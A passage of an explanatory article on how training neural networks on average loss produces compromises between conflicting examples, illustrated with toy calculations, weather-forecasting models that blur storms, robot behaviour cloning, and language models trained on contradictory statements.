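# How training on average loss makes neural networks compromise between conflicting examples

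## What training on average loss means

Training a neural network means adjusting it until its outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. A number called the loss measures the error on each example, and nearly all ordinary training lowers the average of these numbers. The average can be low even when the error on some examples is high. When fitting one example makes the network less accurate on another, the network with the lowest average loss may fit neither well, or it may fit most examples well and the rest poorly.

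### Models, losses and gradients

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, had about 60 million parameters (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*). The training data are pairs of an input and a target, which is the output the model should give for that input.

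The per-example loss measures how badly the model does on one training example. For numerical targets, a common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between output and target. For models that output probabilities, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Cross-entropy is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In a language model, an example is usually a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model predicts from the text before it.

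Write w for the parameters and f₁(w), …, fₙ(w) for the losses on n examples. The average loss is then

L(w) = (1/n) · [f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₙ(w)].

Statisticians call the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk. It stands in for the expected loss over the whole population the examples came from, which nobody can compute. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) presents minimizing the empirical risk as a way to approximate the best predictor for that population.

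Gradient descent is the standard way to lower L. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction: the new w is w − α∇L(w), where α is a small step size. Since the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes,

∇L(w) = (1/n) · [∇f₁(w) + ∇f₂(w) + … + ∇fₙ(w)].

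The gradient of the average loss is the average of the per-example gradients. If one example's gradient is +10 and another's is −10, they cancel, however large the loss on each example is. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) relies on this identity. It treats the loss on each training example as a separate objective, and its method is equivalent to ordinary training when the gradients are combined by averaging.

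Computing n gradients for every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually pick one example or a small batch at random and use its gradient instead. A single step may then increase L, but the expected step follows the full gradient, so the average loss still guides training. The location of the minimum depends only on the proportions of the data. Bottou and colleagues point out that a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one has the same minimizer as the smaller one.

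### Two inputs with different targets

Suppose the data hold just two inputs, a with target 0 and b with target 10, and the loss is squared error. The simplest possible model has one parameter, w, and returns w whatever the input. Its loss on a is w² and its loss on b is (w − 10)², so

L(w) = ½ · [w² + (w − 10)²] = (w − 5)² + 25.

The minimum is at w = 5, with a loss of 25 on each input.

| Output w | Loss on a | Loss on b | Average loss |
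|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 144 | 74 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 9 | 49 | 29 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The gradient of the loss is 2w for a and 2(w − 10) for b. If gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the gradients are initially 0 and −20. Their mean is −10, so the first step moves w to 1. The loss on a rises from 0 to 1, the loss on b falls from 100 to 81, and the average falls from 50 to 41. Each later step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to w = 5. At w = 5, the gradients are +10 and −10, so their mean is zero and w stops moving.

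Bottou and colleagues give a version with many examples, which they credit to the optimization theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. Each example has a bowl-shaped loss, and the lowest points of these losses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average loss is lowest at 0. Far outside that range, all the gradients point the same way, so steps on single random examples make quick progress. Inside it, a step on one example may undo a step on another, and progress slows sharply.

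With a second parameter, the model can return w + vx, where x is 0 for a and 1 for b. If w = 0 and v = 10, it outputs 0 for a and 10 for b, and both losses are zero. The examples conflicted before because the first model was too limited to fit both.

Adding vx helps only if x differs between a and b. If the model receives the same input for both, say x = 0, then w + vx is just w again. A network with a billion parameters would do no better, because a function returns one output for each input. The output with the lowest average loss is again 5, with a loss of 25 on each example.

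### What counts as a compromise

A solution is a compromise on a training example when it meets two conditions. First, the same model could reach a lower loss on that example if trained on it alone. Second, any change to the parameters that lowered the loss on that example would raise the total loss on the other examples by at least as much. At w = 5, the one-parameter model meets both conditions. Trained on a alone, it would output 0 and have no loss. Moving w from 5 to 4 lowers the loss on a by 9 but raises the loss on b by 11. The two-parameter model's best solution is not a compromise, unless the model cannot distinguish a from b.

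The first condition provides a baseline. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), which deals with groups of people instead of single examples, uses "Utopia point" for the lowest losses that each group could have separately. In the example, the Utopia point is a loss of zero on both inputs, and the one-parameter model has a loss of 25 on each.

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (Ding and Spector, 2023) uses "compromises" in much the same sense. It imagines a batch of ten images, nine classified correctly with high probability and one classified wrongly, and suggests that the gradient may improve the nine further at the tenth's expense. Cross-entropy allows this. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.90 to 0.99 on the nine images and falls from 0.10 to 0.05 on the tenth, the average loss falls from about 0.325 to about 0.309. But this exchange soon stops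 lowering the average loss. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for the right answer has size one minus the probability of that answer. Nine images at 0.99 therefore contribute 0.09 in total, and the one at 0.05 contributes 0.95. Whether the tenth image stays wrong depends on how far the model can change its answer there without affecting its answers on the others.

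Unfinished training can look like a compromise. Suppose training stops the one-parameter model at w = 3, where the loss on b is 49. Moving w to 5 would lower the loss on b by 24 and raise the loss on a by only 16. So 24 of the 49 comes from unfinished training, and the other 25 comes from the compromise. Usually nobody can calculate this split exactly for a real network, because the average loss of a deep network has a complicated, nonconvex shape (many valleys, not one bowl), and Bottou and colleagues describe finding its global minimum as intractable. Practitioners also stop early on purpose, since that often gives lower loss on new data.

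Compromise causes loss on the training examples themselves, which is different from error on new data. A model can interpolate, meaning it fits every training example with practically zero loss, and still do badly on new data. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that stores the training answers and responds arbitrarily to anything else. In the two-input example, the two-parameter model returns 5 for a new input at x = 0.5. If the right answer there is 9, the model is wrong by 4, even though it has no loss on a or b. Both problems can occur together, and Ding and Spector say a possible drawback of averaging is that the gains on the favoured examples may be overfitting.

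### The trade-off curve

For two examples, the trade-off curve shows the lowest loss reachable on one for each given loss on the other. Many authors call it the Pareto front, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The one-parameter model traces this curve as w goes from 0 to 10. The losses on a and b go from (0, 100) through (25, 25) to (100, 0), and their square roots always add up to 10. Settings outside that range are off the curve. For example, w = −2 gives losses of 4 and 144, while w = 2 gives 4 and 64, which is the same loss on a and a lower loss on b.

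A global minimum of the average always lies on the curve. The proof takes two lines:

Let w* be the setting of the weights with the lowest average loss, and suppose some other setting w′ did at least as well on every example and better on at least one.

Then the losses at w′ would have a smaller sum, and so a smaller average, than those at w*, which contradicts the choice of w*.

Huang, Nie and Wang (2025) note in *Optimization over the weakly Pareto set and multi-task learning* that the argument works for any weighted sum with positive weights. The plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. The weights determine where on the curve the minimum falls. If the data contain three copies of a for every b, the one-parameter model settles at 2.5, with a loss of 6.25 on a and 56.25 on b.

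Being on the curve means only that no other setting lowers the loss on one example without raising it on another. Even w = 0, with a loss of 100 on b, is on the curve. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a solution of this kind may still be unacceptable on a critical task. Training also doesn't always reach the curve, because gradient methods look for a point where no small step lowers the average loss, and in a nonconvex model such a point may not be on the curve.

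Some points on the curve may also be unreachable with any weighted average of the losses. If all the losses are bowl-shaped, as in the two-input example, every point can be reached with some choice of weights, but this isn't guaranteed for losses of other shapes. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) give an example in which three prediction tasks share a linear network with a single hidden unit. The solution that serves all three about equally well sits in a dip between several surfaces, and no weighted sum of the three losses has its minimum there, so training on a weighted sum ends at a less balanced solution.

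Extra parameters can shrink the whole curve to a single point. In the two-input example, the second parameter shrinks it to (0, 0), provided that a and b are distinguishable.

### Where conflicts come from and how they end

The example contains two sources of conflict. The first is hidden context, which is information that influenced the training labels but is not among the model's inputs. Here, a and b have different targets, but the input does not include whatever made them different. The remedy is a more informative input. The second is limited capacity, where capacity is how much information about the training data a network can store. The one-parameter model can store only one number, but the data contain two. A larger model does help with this second conflict.

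A third source can appear during training even when the final solution fits every example. In the two-parameter model, with both parameters starting at zero and the same step size of 0.1, the loss on a starts at 0, rises to about 8.3 over the first eight steps, and then falls back towards 0. The loss rises because w affects both outputs, and b's large error drives w up before v has grown enough to take over. This is gradient conflict, in which a step that helps one example harms another, to first order. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that gradients for different tokens become systematically opposed early in the training of language models, and they attribute an abrupt slowdown in learning to this opposition.

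A fourth source of conflict is people wanting different things. Suppose a and b are the same answer to the same question, but one person scores it 0 and another scores it 10. If the model's input does not identify the scorer, the arithmetic is the same as when information is missing, but there may be no single correct score. People can also disagree about what training should aim for. Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2020) observe in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* that when several parties develop a model together, their preferences among its objectives often clash. Giving every objective equal weight can then improve the average while seriously harming one of them.

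The same two targets, 0 for a and 10 for b, can lead to different results. If the model can't tell a from b and is trained with squared error, it gives a blended output of 5, which matches neither target. If it instead assigns probabilities to the answers "0" and "10" and is trained with cross-entropy, the average loss is lowest when it gives each a probability of one half, a mixed distribution in which 5 never appears. Some examples can also be sacrificed. With three copies of a, one of b, and absolute error as the loss, the best single output is exactly 0, which fits a perfectly and leaves b with an error of 10. If the input shows which case is which and the model has the capacity to use that information, its behaviour can depend on context, and it can give each case its own target.

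## One input with several right answers

Training data often contain the same input with different targets. For example, two drivers come to the same obstacle, and one steers left while the other steers right. The loss determines which output a model learns for such an input. Squared error leads to the mean of the targets, absolute error to the median, and zero-one error, which counts wrong answers, to the most common target. Cross-entropy, also called log loss, leads to probabilities that match the frequencies of the targets.

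### What each loss settles on

Assume the model is flexible enough to change its output for one input without affecting its outputs for others. The average loss is then lowest when each input gets the best output for its own targets, so it is enough to study a single input. Let t stand for its targets, m for their mean and c for the model's output. For squared error,

average of (c − t)² = (c − m)² + variance of t.

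The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best output is c = m. The variance remains as a loss that training can't remove. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived this result for neural networks. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output approaches the conditional average, which is the average of the targets for that input.

For absolute error, the loss is the distance |c − t|. Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the distance from every target below it and subtracts it from the distance to every target above it. The average loss is therefore lowest when half the targets lie on each side of c, which makes c the median. Moving an extreme target further away changes the mean but not the median.

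Zero-one error is 0 for an exactly right answer and 1 for anything else. If the network outputs c, its average error is the share of targets that differ from c, so the best output is the most common target, or mode. Gradient descent can't use this loss directly, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. In practice, a network learns probabilities with log loss, and a separate step picks the most likely answer. Bishop notes that this choice gives the fewest misclassifications.

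With log loss, the model gives a probability qₖ to each possible answer k. If answer k makes up a share pₖ of the targets, the average loss is −Σ pₖ log qₖ. The amount by which this exceeds the loss at q = p is

Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. Since log u is at most u − 1, the sum Σ pₖ log(qₖ / pₖ) is at most Σ (qₖ − pₖ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q = p. The average loss is therefore lowest when the network gives each conflicting answer a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is called frequency matching.

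Log loss also produces an average, as Bishop points out. If (1, 0) stands for "left" and (0, 1) for "right", the mean of the labels gives the frequency of each answer, and both log loss and squared error are minimized by predicting it. Averaging is harmless here because the mean of the labels is a valid set of probabilities, whereas the mean of several steering angles may be an angle that no driver would choose.

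### Steering around an obstacle

Suppose 70% of drivers steer 30 degrees left of an obstacle and 30% steer 30 degrees right. The model's input is the same in every case. Counting left as positive, the mean steering angle is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 degrees. If the obstacle extends more than 12 degrees left of centre, a car that follows the mean hits it.

| Steering angle | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Wrong answers |
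|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | 1,080 | 18 | 30% |
| 12° left | 756 | 25.2 | 100% |
| Straight ahead | 900 | 30 | 100% |
| 30° right | 2,520 | 42 | 70% |

Squared error is lowest at 12 degrees left, even though that angle is wrong every time. Even driving straight at the obstacle has a lower squared error than turning 30 degrees left, as 70% of drivers do. That turn is 60 degrees away from the minority's choice, and squaring gives such a large distance a lot of weight. Absolute error and zero-one error are both lowest at 30 degrees left, which is the median and the mode. Minimizing either one gives an action that drivers actually take, but it is wrong for the other 30% of the examples.

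The median is less reliable when the split is close. If exactly half the drivers go each way, every angle from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right has an average absolute error of 30 degrees, so the loss doesn't penalize driving straight into the obstacle. If the share of drivers going left falls from 51% to 49%, the median jumps from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, while the mean moves only from 0.6 degrees left to 0.6 degrees right.

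Suppose a model trained with log loss assigns probabilities to two actions, "30 degrees left" and "30 degrees right". Assigning 70% to left and 30% to right gives an average loss of 0.61. An even split gives 0.69, and 90% to 10% gives 0.76. Assigning 100% to left gives an infinite loss, because 30% of drivers steer right and the model gives that action zero probability.

The 12-degree turn is a blended output, and the 70/30 split is a mixed distribution. Language models trained on contradictory text produce mixed distributions over the next token. Models trained to predict a single score can output a blend when the raters disagree.

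Given a mixed distribution, the car still has to choose an action. It could always take the most likely one, or it could draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Drawing again at every moment would make the car swerve back and forth, since the chance of drawing "left" ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Many robot controllers reduce this problem by choosing a short sequence of actions at a time.

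If the drivers who went right were about to take an exit, their planned route is context missing from the input. Adding it would let even a model trained on squared error steer 30 degrees in the correct direction each time.

### How a network can output a distribution

A network choosing between two actions only needs to output two probabilities. It can't output one for every possible steering angle, joint position or temperature, because these vary continuously. One solution is to divide the range into bins and train with log loss on the bins. Bishop's mixture density networks instead keep the quantity continuous and describe its distribution as a sum of bell curves.

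For each bell curve (a Gaussian), the network outputs a centre, a width and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With two Gaussians and one steering angle, that makes six numbers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the whole mixture assigns to the recorded target. In the steering example, the network can place narrow Gaussians at 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

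The two centres stay apart because each target mainly affects the Gaussian most likely to have produced it. A driver who steers right barely affects the centre of the left-hand Gaussian. With a single Gaussian of fixed width, the same loss reduces to squared error and the centre returns to 12 degrees left. Bishop tested the method on a toy problem and on finding joint angles that would put the end of a robot arm at a given point. Often more than one set of angles works, but the average of two such sets can put the arm somewhere else.

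Diffusion models sample from a mixed distribution by removing noise. During training, the program adds random noise to a target, and the network learns to recover the target from the noisy version. The loss is usually squared error, so the best output is again a mean, but only of the targets that could have led to that noisy value. Suppose the noisy steering angle is 10 degrees left. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100 degrees, the noisy angle gives little information about the original, and the best guess is 12.7 degrees left. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees, the original was almost certainly 30 degrees left, and the best guess is 29.9 degrees left.

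To generate an answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Its early guesses are blends of the real targets, but as the noise shrinks, the value moves towards one of them. Different starting noise leads to different answers, and about 70% of them are on the left. Flow models are similar, and learn which way to move at each point between noise and data. Both kinds of model usually run the network several times to produce one sample.

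A third kind of model takes random numbers as an extra input and produces a different output for each draw. Its loss can be the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the average distance from the model's samples to the real outcome minus half the average distance between two of its samples. The second term keeps the samples from collapsing onto one value. If the output doesn't depend on the random input, the score is the absolute error. On the obstacle example, a model that always steers 12 degrees left scores 25.2, one that always steers 30 degrees left scores 18, and one that samples left and right in a 70/30 ratio scores 12.6, the lowest possible.

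### Why weather forecasts blur

Weather forecasting provides the clearest evidence of blending in large models. Measurements of the atmosphere are incomplete and small differences grow quickly, so nearly identical inputs lead to different weather a week later. The first successful neural forecasting systems, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast of 2023, were trained on squared error and produced one forecast for each starting state. In forecasts many days ahead, their maps became too smooth and their storms too weak.

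Squared error penalizes a forecast twice for putting a storm in the wrong place, once where the storm really was and once where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it favors compromise. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will appear in one of four places with equal probability. A forecast that picks one place has an expected total squared error of 150, because it is right a quarter of the time and otherwise makes two errors of 100 each. Forecasting no storm gives an error of 100. The forecast with the lowest expected error, 75, puts a storm of strength 2.5 in all four places, even though that pattern will not occur.

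In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) worked out how much smoothing minimises squared error. If the real pattern has strength 1, the forecast has strength s, and the correlation between them is ρ, the expected squared error is s² + 1 − 2sρ, which is lowest at s = ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast of realistic strength has an error of 1, while one at half strength has an error of 0.75. Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, and all features are harder to predict further ahead, so minimising the error means weakening small features first, and weakening them more at longer lead times.

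GraphCast behaved as this calculation predicts. During training, the strength of the features it forecast closely followed their correlation with the real weather. Its five-day forecasts lacked a quarter of the energy in patterns about 1,250 km across, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart.

To test whether the loss was responsible, Subich and colleagues changed it and trained the existing model further. At each scale, squared error consists of a penalty for having the wrong strength and a penalty for poor correlation, and the correlation penalty shrinks when the forecast gets weaker. In their modified loss, weakening the forecast no longer reduces the correlation penalty. After about 26 GPU-days of training with this loss, the finest scale that the model represented realistically went from 1,250 km to 160 km. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions placed the storm within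 about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the new version was no better at predicting position, but its storms were about as strong as those in the weather data it had trained on.

The same extra training with ordinary squared error left the forecasts blurred, which rules out training time as the explanation. Absolute error also blurred them, though somewhat less at medium scales. In the four-place example, each place has no storm three times out of four, so choosing either the median or the most common outcome at each place gives a map with no storm. A loss that avoids blends when predicting one steering angle can still erase a storm when it applies separately to every point on a map.

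A model trained with the modified loss produces one sharp forecast, with storms of plausible strength that may be in the wrong places. The forecast doesn't show where else the storms could occur.

### Forecasting many possible futures

Weather agencies have long dealt with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. The leading physics-based ensemble is ENS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenCast, a neural counterpart built at Google DeepMind. GenCast is a diffusion model that takes two successive states of the atmosphere and samples the state 12 hours later. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with different noise produces another forecast.

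GenCast was trained on weather data from 1979 to 2018 and tested on data from 2019. It had a better CRPS than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. Its individual forecasts stayed sharp even at 15 days, while the average of 50 of them was blurred. This is expected, because each forecast is one possible future and the blur comes only from averaging them.

Price and colleagues also trained a model with the same architecture to make single forecasts, then varied its starting conditions slightly to produce an ensemble. Those forecasts were blurred and overconfident, and GenCast had a better CRPS on 99% of the targets. Still, the simpler model matched or beat ENS on 82% of them. Training the model to predict the average had made it a useful forecaster, but varying its starting conditions did not reproduce the full range of possible weather.

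Later models have mostly pursued the same aim with different methods. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, which is trained directly on CRPS. FGN consists of four separately trained networks, each with about 180 million parameters. At each forecast step, a network receives 32 random numbers that influence all its layers, and it computes the next state in a single pass. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster.

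FGN's maps make sense as a whole, even though its loss scores each location separately. A collection of unrelated local forecasters could do well on that loss without ever producing a coherent storm. Alet and colleagues speculate that the random input keeps the maps coherent. Just 32 numbers control the variation in about 87 million outputs, so the network can hardly vary one place independently of its neighbours. The forecasts also contain faint honeycomb patterns, which may come from tying neighbouring places together too tightly.

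*ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, training a flow model to turn a single blurred, deterministic forecast into samples of realistic weather. The model outperformed ENS on all the main variables of WeatherBench, a standard forecasting benchmark.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones uses the FGN method and adds records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.8% of weather targets and a better CRPS than ENS on 99.2%. Five days ahead, the ensemble's average position for a storm was off by 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. The system now produces 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone, up from 50 in 2025, according to *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026).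 A larger ensemble is more likely to include rare developments that an average would dilute, such as the sudden strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

Researchers outside Google have confirmed much of the improvement in storm tracks. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared neural ensembles with ENS on 178 tropical cyclones, scoring each ensemble by the probability it gave to where the storm went. FGN beat ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data, and a version of GenCast beat ENS on 78%. They also showed why a mean position can mislead. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the ENS forecasts split into separate clusters a few days ahead, and their average could fall between them.

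FGN and GenCast both still predicted peak winds that were too weak. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the same persistent tendency in AI weather models generally. Averaging over possible futures can't fully explain it, because FGN and GenCast produce separate futures. It is partly due to the training data, whose grid is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. Even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would predict winds that were too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones avoids this problem by learning from the observed strength of past storms.

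### Do robots average their actions?

In behaviour cloning, a robot learns from recorded demonstrations. Its network receives camera images or sensor readings and learns to output the demonstrator's action. People do the same task in different ways, so researchers expected networks trained on squared error to average the demonstrated actions and output one that fails, like the 12-degree turn.

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) replaced the single output with a diffusion model that generates robot actions from noise. The paper credits the method with representing several valid actions, training stably and handling long action sequences. The first of these is still a common explanation for why diffusion helps. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes mode-averaging as a basic limitation of older behaviour cloning that diffusion overcame, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also presents generative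 models as a response to the variety in human demonstrations.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation and found little support for it on standard benchmarks. The paper compared flow models with regression networks, which output one action and train on squared error. Earlier comparisons had often given generative models newer and better architectures than regression networks, but this one used the same architectures for both, across 28 benchmarks. The flow models were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that need high precision, such as inserting a part. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can often go around either side, the two performed about equally well.

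If a flow model had learned two separate ways to act, the average of its samples should fall between them and fail. Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions for the same observation and had the robot perform their mean. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a set of kitchen tasks, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. Plots of the sampled actions also showed a single cluster, even in situations chosen because two actions seemed equally good. The models' success therefore didn't depend on reproducing any variety in the demonstrations.

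In a further test, the researchers removed the conflict from the data. They let a trained flow model perform the task without randomness and used the recordings as new demonstrations, so that each observation had exactly one correct action. Flow still had a higher success rate than regression, 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% when trained on the original human demonstrations. Regression improved and the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so averaging may explain part of the original difference. Conflicting actions can't explain the 8 points that remain. The two datasets could also differ in other ways, such as how smooth the movements are.

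Pan and colleagues then built a model that keeps two features of flow models but doesn't learn a distribution. It first predicts an action, which it learns to do with squared error. A second step then refines a scaled-down copy of that prediction, using what the model learned from training on noisy versions of the correct action. The model uses no randomness when controlling the robot. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, it did about as well as the flow model. All four methods in the comparison started from the same pre-trained robot model.

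| Success rate on LIBERO | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
| Regression, absolute error | 95.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 62.4% |
| Flow model | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Two-step model | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

The results for absolute error also fit poorly with the averaging explanation. In the steering example, training on absolute error produces a real action, while training on squared error doesn't. If averaged actions were the main cause of failure, absolute error should usually do better than squared error, but it did worse on three of the four sets of tasks.

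People do act in different ways, but Pan and colleagues attribute the small amount of averaging to how rarely two conflicting actions come with nearly the same observation. A robot's observation contains many numbers, and a dataset holds relatively few demonstrations. A network can therefore fit both actions by changing its output quickly between one observation and the next. In the kitchen tasks, where demonstrators worked in different orders, regression produced about as many different orders as the flow model did. The regression model's output for each observation was fixed, but small differences in what the robot observed led it to work in different orders.

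When identical observations are paired with two different actions, regression does predict an action between the two. The benchmarks contain few such cases. Larger datasets covering many tasks could contain more, but Pan and colleagues leave that question open. They also don't know exactly why two supervised steps work better than one. The successful models kept their actions closer to the demonstrators' when the robot drifted into unfamiliar situations, but nobody has explained how the training produces this effect.

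The problem is harder for weather models. Their inputs also contain millions of numbers, and no two days are identical, so a network could in principle memorize what followed each one. That wouldn't help with a new day, because the inputs leave out details of the atmosphere that affect what happens next. The best prediction under squared error is therefore an average of the possible outcomes, even if every training input is unique.

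### When the mean is the right answer

One could argue that averaging is not a mistake in any of these cases. A forecaster whose pay depends on squared error should report the mean, because every other answer has a higher expected error. In the steering example, the mean has an expected squared error of 756, while a random draw from the correct 70/30 distribution has twice that, 1,512. By that standard, the blur in a weather map is a sensible response to uncertainty.

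The objection is arithmetically correct, and it applies to some real uses. Someone estimating the total energy output of many wind farms may care mostly about the average. But a good distribution also provides a good mean, since anyone can average samples from it. The mean of GenCast's ensemble had a squared error no higher than that of ENS on 96% of targets. FGN's mean had a lower root mean squared error than GenCast's on every target, by 5.8% on average, even though FGN never trained on squared error. The distribution can't be recovered from the mean, because an average of 12 degrees left could come from the 70/30 split or from every driver choosing 12 degrees left.

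Calculating one quantity from the mean of another can also give the wrong average. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 metres per second, from the east or the west with equal probability. The average of the two wind vectors is zero, so a forecast based on it shows calm air, although the average speed is 10 metres per second. In an earlier version of their *GenCast* study, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found that wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts were much too low on average, while those calculated from GenCast's samples had almost no bias. A forecaster scored on squared error for wind speed should therefore calculate the speed in each sample and then average the speeds.

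Many decisions depend on the chance of crossing a threshold. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage the heatwave would do to an unprepared city, preparation is worthwhile whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5%. A forecast of the average temperature doesn't include that probability. The right decision can differ between two forecasts with the same average if only one includes a small chance of extreme heat.

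A driver needs one steering angle that avoids a collision, and knowing exactly how many other drivers went right adds little. Squared error measures only the distance to each recorded angle, so it can be fairly low for an angle halfway between two safe routes, even if that angle would cause a crash.

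## Contradictory statements in a language model's training text

The training text of language models often contradicts itself. One web page may give a person's birth year as 1912 and another as 1921. Because language models train with log loss, a model with enough data and capacity should give each year a probability equal to its share of the training text, and should never answer with a year in between.

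### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text, a language model uses the preceding text, called the context, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The target is the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its targets, so a lower average loss means a higher probability for the training text.

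*LLM Biases* (2026) proves that frequency matching minimizes log loss here too, provided that the model can choose its probabilities for each context freely.

Suppose 70% of the documents about a person give 1912 as the birth year, 30% give 1921, and each digit is a token. After "19", the model gives "1" a probability of 70% and "2" a probability of 30%. After "191" the next digit is always 2, and after "192" it is always 1. Sampling one digit at a time therefore produces 1912 seven times in ten and 1921 three times in ten. It never mixes the two into 1911 or 1922. A network trained with squared error to output the year as a number would output the weighted average, 1914.7.

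Real models can't set their probabilities for each context independently, because all contexts share the same parameters. Most long contexts occur only once, so a model has to pool statements with the same meaning but different wording. Experiments are needed to determine whether it matches the frequencies in its training text in practice.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for competing answers inside trained models. They further trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. They trained another copy of the model on the same people without the contradictory biographies. At each layer, the researchers read off a provisional prediction and calculated its entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows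 as the probability spreads out. Entropy fell through the middle layers of both models. In the last eight layers, it continued towards 0 in the model trained without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 in bits, but an average over many people can't show whether each fact was split evenly. Three other language models showed the same pattern.

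### Correct and incorrect solutions at equal frequency

If models only match frequencies, a true statement has no advantage over a false one that appears equally often. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

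The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In one version the errors are random. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, produces all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent.

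The score is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …].

The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for the problem, about 12 on average for random errors. Only one of them is in the corpus, and it appears as often as the correct solution. A model that matches the corpus frequencies therefore scores 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible.

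| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors of equal length | Pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% | 87.4% |

When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions, nine points more than their frequency in the training text. A model of the same size assigned them 59.4% when trained on a second corpus, which came from a different generator and had only one solution per problem.

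Smaller models put some probability on wrong solutions that never appeared in training, and all of it counts against the correct solution in their score, so their low scores don't show that they favoured errors. Krestnikov estimated how much this lowers the score by training models on a related corpus with no false rule, where the ideal score is 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored 64.1%. On the second corpus, correct solutions already had an advantage at 12 million parameters, with a share of 57.6%.

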